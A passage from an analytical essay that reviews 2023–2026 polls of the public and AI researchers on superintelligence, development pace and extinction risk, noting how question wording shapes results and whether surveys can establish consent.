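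Several signatories repeated Hay's claim. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" to aim for it, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). But people choose whether to sign a petition, so even this many signatures are weak evidence of what everyone else wants.

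The institute's report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first received explanations of terms such as "superhuman AI". Of those surveyed, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop such AI until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible".

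In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned the second figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes too far, because the 95 per cent must include people who wanted some intermediate speed or had no opinion. The 64 per cent also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it under the right conditions. The survey separated these two groups when it asked about "expert-level" AI, and 17 per cent said never while 40 per cent said not until it was safe.

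Other polls that asked different questions found similar caution. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The two figures of 64 per cent measure different opinions, because someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a ban.

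Poll results depend partly on the options offered. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. The poll didn't offer the option of developing AI carefully while staying ahead, which many people might have preferred. On 16–18 September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* surveyed 2,051 adults. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

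Question wording was already affecting poll results in 2023. The Sentience Institute found that 49 per cent of Americans thought AI development was too fast, while 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 19 per cent weren't sure. In another poll that year, 72 per cent preferred slowing AI down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up. Part of the difference may come from people who don't know how fast AI is developing but feel that slower would be safer.

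Few polls ask directly whether people want superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63 per cent of voters in a September 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans said regulation should actively prevent it. The polling company Public First found that 23 per cent of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 44 per cent hadn't known leading AI companies were trying to.

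There is less evidence from other countries. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, so American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Opinions about AI in daily life are also weak evidence of what people think about an intelligence explosion.

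### What AI researchers say

In a 2025 Pew survey cited in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 answers were usable. It asked respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. They split almost evenly, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. Staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, and everyone answered before the incidents of 2026.

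In the 2023 round, about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so a person can think AI will probably turn out well and still consider it too dangerous to launch.

A newer but much smaller survey found less optimism. Cybernews, a technology website, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 29.1 per cent expected a bad one. With so few people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the sample was random. The questions also differed between the two surveys, so the fall from 68 to 48.5 per cent doesn't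 show that researchers have changed their minds.

Playtech reports that almost 40 per cent of respondents wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development. If both describe the same survey, as seems likely, the figures differ mainly because Sandle's also includes those who wanted to stop altogether.

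Small changes in a question can affect experts' answers as much as the public's. In the 2023 round, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. When asked specifically about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41 and 51 per cent gave at least that chance, depending on the phrasing, according to IFLScience. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that questions framed in this way promote the fear they are supposed to measure. Portfolio reports that when a separate study asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The results don't contradict each other, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

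Wording made a much larger difference to the researchers' dates. In the 2024 round, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 56-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast, and they may not have a settled opinion about whether the outcome would be good.

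### What a vote can decide

Surveys are better evidence about consent. Depending on the question, between 5 and 23 per cent of Americans supported the fastest option or thought superintelligence was worth trying to build. Companies racing to build it therefore can't claim the public has agreed. But many people would accept it once scientists were confident it was safe, so most of the opposition might disappear if the technology improved.

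Americans make up about 4 per cent of the people a launch would put at risk, so even a large majority of them could not consent for everyone. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't say how strong public support would have to be, or in which countries. Häggström's demand for a solid majority of the world's population is clearer, but none of these surveys could show that such a majority exists. The surveys also didn't describe the actual trade-off between a stated chance of extinction and a stated number of extra years of life.

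If somebody ran that survey, it could show whether people accepted the bargain, but researchers would still have to estimate the odds some other way. People have a right to vote on a dam above their houses, but whether it would hold depends on the rock and the concrete, and voters on either side could be wrong about those.
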